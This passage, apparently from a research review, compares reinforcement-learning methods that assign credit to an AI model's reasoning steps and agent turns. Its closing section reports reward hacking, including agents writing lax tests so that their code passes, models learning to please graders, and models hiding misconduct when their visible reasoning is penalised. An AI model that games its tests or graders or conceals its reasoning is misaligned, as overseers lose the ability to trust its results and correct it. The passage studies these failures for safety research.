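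Progress rewards may help more on hard problems. Setlur and Kumar describe an earlier experiment with a related method, which scored progress within a single solution. The experiment compared models trained with and without the progress reward on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model trained with the reward solved many of these problems, while the model trained only on outcomes rarely solved any. Setlur and Kumar helped develop the method, and Kumar is also an author of the MRT paper, so independent replications would be valuable.

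### A mixed result beyond the training budget

To test larger budgets, Qu and colleagues made their models continue by adding words such as "Wait" up to eight times. Each continuation could be up to 2,048 tokens long. They ran the test on AIME 2025 with both versions of MRT.

In the imitation version, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with MRT did better than its competitors after two, four and six continuations, but its accuracy dropped at eight. The model that imitated its own successes without regard to progress got worse throughout.

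In the reinforcement learning version, MRT started with higher accuracy, but all the methods extrapolated about equally well. This is the closer comparison with GRPO, and it provides no evidence that the progress bonus made extra tokens more useful.

The main text gives a more favourable impression because it reports regret, and MRT had the lowest regret at every budget. Regret averages over the whole response, including the part within the training budget. If one model levels off at 40% and another at 37%, the first will still have lower regret at larger budgets even though neither is improving.

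The training budget is also unclear. The text gives 16,000 tokens, but the list of settings for the reinforcement learning version gives a maximum response length of 24,576 tokens. If the list is correct, only the two largest budgets in that test, about 28,700 and 32,800 tokens, exceeded the training budget.

A progress bonus could protect long reasoning under a tight cap. A truncated rollout that had raised the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 would still earn a bonus of 0.4α, while a finished wrong answer that made no progress would earn nothing. Forced answers had a similar effect in the JetBrains experiment. But MRT's responses averaged about 5,000 tokens during training, so the cap probably cut off few of them. Nobody has tried MRT under a cap as tight as the ones that damaged the JetBrains models.

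In a separate experiment, small Llama models ran for much longer. They learned to write a solution, find the faulty step and go back to correct it. Training covered one such correction, but at test time the researchers repeated the cycle many times, keeping only the last 2,048 tokens in context. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO needed 1.6 times as many tokens as one trained with MRT. Both could keep going, so the short window, like Delethink's, was probably much of the reason.

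Outcome-only training can also encourage steady progress if the token cap rises in stages. Qu and colleagues examined two checkpoints of DeepScaleR, which its developers trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens and then 16,000. The earlier checkpoint had lower regret at nearly every budget. When Qu and colleagues made the earlier checkpoint continue to 16,000 tokens, its regret was similar to the later checkpoint's.

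### Dividing credit among an agent's turns

For agents, returning to every state to try alternative actions would take far too many rollouts, so most turn-level methods are designed to extract the same information from existing rollouts.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called GiGPO. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state. GiGPO finds these repeated states, compares the actions the agent took from each, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

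Suppose a shopping agent sees the same search page in two attempts. In the first, it opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In the second, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. GiGPO multiplies a later reward by 0.95 for every step of delay. With a reward of 1 for buying the right product, the three actions from the search page score as follows:

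| Action | Steps until purchase | Discounted reward | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 1 | 0.95 | +0.81 |
| Open the wrong product | 3 | 0.86 | +0.60 |
| Go to the next page | Never | 0 | −1.41 |

The order is right, but opening the wrong product still gets a large positive score because the agent recovered. The method scores an action by what followed it, without checking whether the action was sensible. *Every Step Counts* (2026), which proposes a competing method for database queries, makes the same criticism.

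With GiGPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded about 86% of the time on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 77.6%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the better of GiGPO's two versions beat GRPO by around 9 to 11 percentage points. These results are averages over three training runs. GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second of each training step, which lasted roughly six minutes.

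GiGPO suits simulated homes and shops, where agents can revisit the same state. On ALFWorld, more than 65% of the groups of matching states contained at least two visits. An agent that edits code or searches the web may never see exactly the same state twice, and GiGPO then reduces to ordinary GRPO. *A²TGPO* (2026), another competitor, reports only marginal gains from GiGPO on search tasks for this reason.

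*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matches whole steps instead of states. If several attempts take the same action in the same recent context and get the same result, SALT gives that step the average of their advantages. Every other step keeps the advantage of its own attempt. In the earlier example of 8 attempts at a bug, 2 of them successful, a step found in all 8 gets an advantage of 0. A step found in both successes and two failures gets (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4, or about +0.58.

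If the matching steps had exactly the same text and context, averaging their scores would hardly change the training, because the separate updates already add up to the same total. Averaging matters mainly because the agent writes different reasoning before the same action, and SALT stops that reasoning from getting very different scores. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that SALT does not help with actions that occur only once. In a long rollout, the decisive action may be one of these.

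SALT improved on GRPO by 3 to 5 points on ALFWorld and 3 to 4 on WebShop, which were smaller gains than GiGPO's. With a different training algorithm, one WebShop result fell by 1.6 points. When SALT matched steps by comparing only the latest action and result, it merged steps that were not equivalent and did worse than GRPO.

The results in the GiGPO and SALT papers are hard to compare because their baseline scores differ. Plain GRPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 72.8% on ALFWorld in the GiGPO paper and 81.8% in the SALT paper. That 9-point difference is almost three times SALT's gain over plain GRPO.

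### Step credit against plain outcome rewards on AppWorld

Some environments automatically give feedback on individual steps. *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GVPO, a method that keeps the reward for the final result but also adjusts the credit for individual steps according to the errors an agent's code produces when it runs. A crash is good evidence that a line of code was wrong, but code that runs without errors can still do the wrong thing, such as paying the wrong person.

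AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, allows a rough comparison. Pu and colleagues collect scores for several methods, including LOOP, which scores each attempt by the share of final tests it passes and gives no credit for individual steps.

| Method | Model | Source of credit | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANOPY, at its training limit | Qwen3-14B | Final result only | 79.5% | 54.6% |
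| GVPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Final result and code errors | 72.6% | 49.4% |
| LOOP | Qwen2.5-32B | Share of final tests passed | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| SALT | Qwen2.5-32B | Final result, averaged over shared steps | 66.2% | 36.8% |

GVPO and LOOP used the same starting model and tied on the normal tasks. CANOPY, which used no step credit, did best, but it started from a newer model and used four times as many rollouts per task as SALT. The table isn't enough to tell which kind of reward is better, but it shows that outcome-only reward did not hold the weaker agents back. With enough attempts at each task, comparing final results may already provide much of the information that step credit is meant to supply.

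SALT's gain over plain GRPO on the harder tasks is uncertain because its paper gives two different scores for GRPO. The results table lists 36.3%, which makes the gain half a percentage point. The text lists 30.1% and a gain of 6.7 points.

### Training with 3 turns and testing with 25

The main results for GiGPO and SALT include no test with more turns than in training. This is a serious gap because the GRPO-trained agents that Zhu and colleagues studied lost their lead under tight turn limits, even when those limits left plenty of room to improve. A comparison at a single turn limit could therefore be misleading about step rewards too.

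The best test so far comes from Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a program, write tests for it, run them and revise the program. Training allowed at most 3 turns. The final program earned a reward for the share of the official tests it passed, and each turn earned its own reward:

- A revised program earned the change in its pass rate. Going from 40% to 70% earned 0.3.
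- A set of tests earned the share that a known correct solution passed, so tests with wrong expected answers scored badly.

On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 34.8% after the first turn to 38.7% after 25. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, it rose from 30.4% with 8 turns to 33.6% with 25. To isolate the effect of the turn rewards, the researchers also trained a version with only the outcome reward and tested both versions with 8 turns.

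| Reward during training | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Correct programs spoiled by revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 36.1% | 27.4% | 1.3% and 2.4% |
| Outcome and turn rewards | 37.7% | 30.4% | None |

The turn rewards helped, and the last column suggests this is because a model that writes reliable tests can tell when its program already works and leaves it alone. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that extra attempts help when a model is good at checking its answers.

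But the researchers ran this comparison only at 8 turns. Without an outcome-only result at 25 turns, we can't tell whether the lead grows with the budget or just reflects better training. The agent also kept only the last three turns in its context, so its context at turn 20 looked much like its context at turn 4. As with Reasoning Cache, avoiding long contexts may explain much of the extrapolation.

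Turn rewards can also change how quickly an agent learns to take more turns. *TRACE*, the 2026 paper on finer-grained rewards, credits a turn when the information it retrieves makes the known answer easier for a reference model to predict. Interactions grew longer earlier in training with this reward than with GRPO, which discourages every search in a failed attempt, including the useful ones. This doesn't show whether the agent would benefit from a larger limit after training.

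### The costs of scoring steps

Human step labels are expensive, especially for harder tasks. A teacher can check a line of school algebra in seconds, but judging one edit in a large codebase may take an engineer an hour. Automated measures of progress replace this labour with compute. The imitation version of MRT sampled 20 answers at each point where it measured progress, so a response with 10 segments needed about 200 extra answers.

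Other methods use a trained model to judge each turn. In his survey, Zhang describes one that asks a language model to evaluate turns and another whose judge can see information hidden from the agent. Any learned judge makes mistakes, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards. A judge that scores every step gives the agent many more chances to find such behaviour than one that scores only the result.

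Even exact step rewards can create new loopholes. Jin and colleagues worried that their agent would write trivial programs because those are easy to test, so they did not apply the reward for good tests to the turn that wrote the program.

Partial credit has a different weakness, which is that it can reward attempts that fail the task. Suppose an agent has to pay a roommate, record the payment and send a message. An attempt that pays the wrong person but does everything else passes most of the tests, so partial credit makes the agent more likely to repeat the mistake. Partial credit does provide a training signal when every attempt at a task fails, so developers with small groups of rollouts find it useful. CANOPY used large groups, and adding partial credit lowered its score by 1.8 points in a single run.

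### The alignment case for supervising process

Some researchers favour process supervision for safety reasons, regardless of its effect on accuracy. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue that AI systems should work through steps that people can understand and evaluate. Training on outcomes rewards anything that produces a good score, including gaming the measurement. People may also have to wait years to see the outcome of a long-term decision, but they can judge the reasoning now.

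Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a version of this idea into a training method, *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). At each step, an overseer scores how useful the action looks for the future. Training optimises only that step's score, so nothing that happens later can reinforce the action.

Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Lax tests earn an approval score of 0.4, but the code then passes easily and earns 1.0. Strict tests earn 0.8, and the code then earns 0.5 on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours lax tests, by 1.4 to 1.3. MONA trains the test-writing step on the approval score alone, so it favours strict tests.

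In this example, both methods give the agent the same process reward, but MONA stops the later reward from reinforcing the earlier step. In three simple environments, including one like this, ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step reward hacking, and MONA prevented it even though the overseer could not detect it.

MRT, GiGPO, SALT and GVPO do not offer the safety benefits that Stuhlmüller and Byun describe, because they all let the final result reinforce earlier steps. Most of them try to assign credit to those steps more precisely, which could help an agent learn a shortcut faster if its success depends on one.

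One objection to the alignment argument is that rewarding steps by approval limits what a model can learn. Outcome rewards can reinforce a useful strategy that no reviewer would have recognised, and MONA is designed to give up this benefit. Developers who compete on performance may not accept the loss. Lightman and colleagues found no such trade-off in maths, where step supervision produced both better results and more understandable reasoning. But experts can check the steps of a maths solution with some confidence, which is true of few agent tasks.

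Another reply is that a model can learn to please the reviewer. MONA prevents the agent from learning to set up a later reward, but the agent can still learn to make a single step look better than it is. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied became more inclined to do whatever they expected the grader to reward, and a model like that could do the same when a grader scores each step.

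A further difficulty with supervising written reasoning is that the model's answer may depend little on it, as Yu and colleagues found for many of their puzzles. Penalising visible reasoning for signs of misconduct can also teach a model to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. Reviewing actions, such as an edit to a test file or a payment, avoids this problem, but the reviewer still has to understand each action's consequences.
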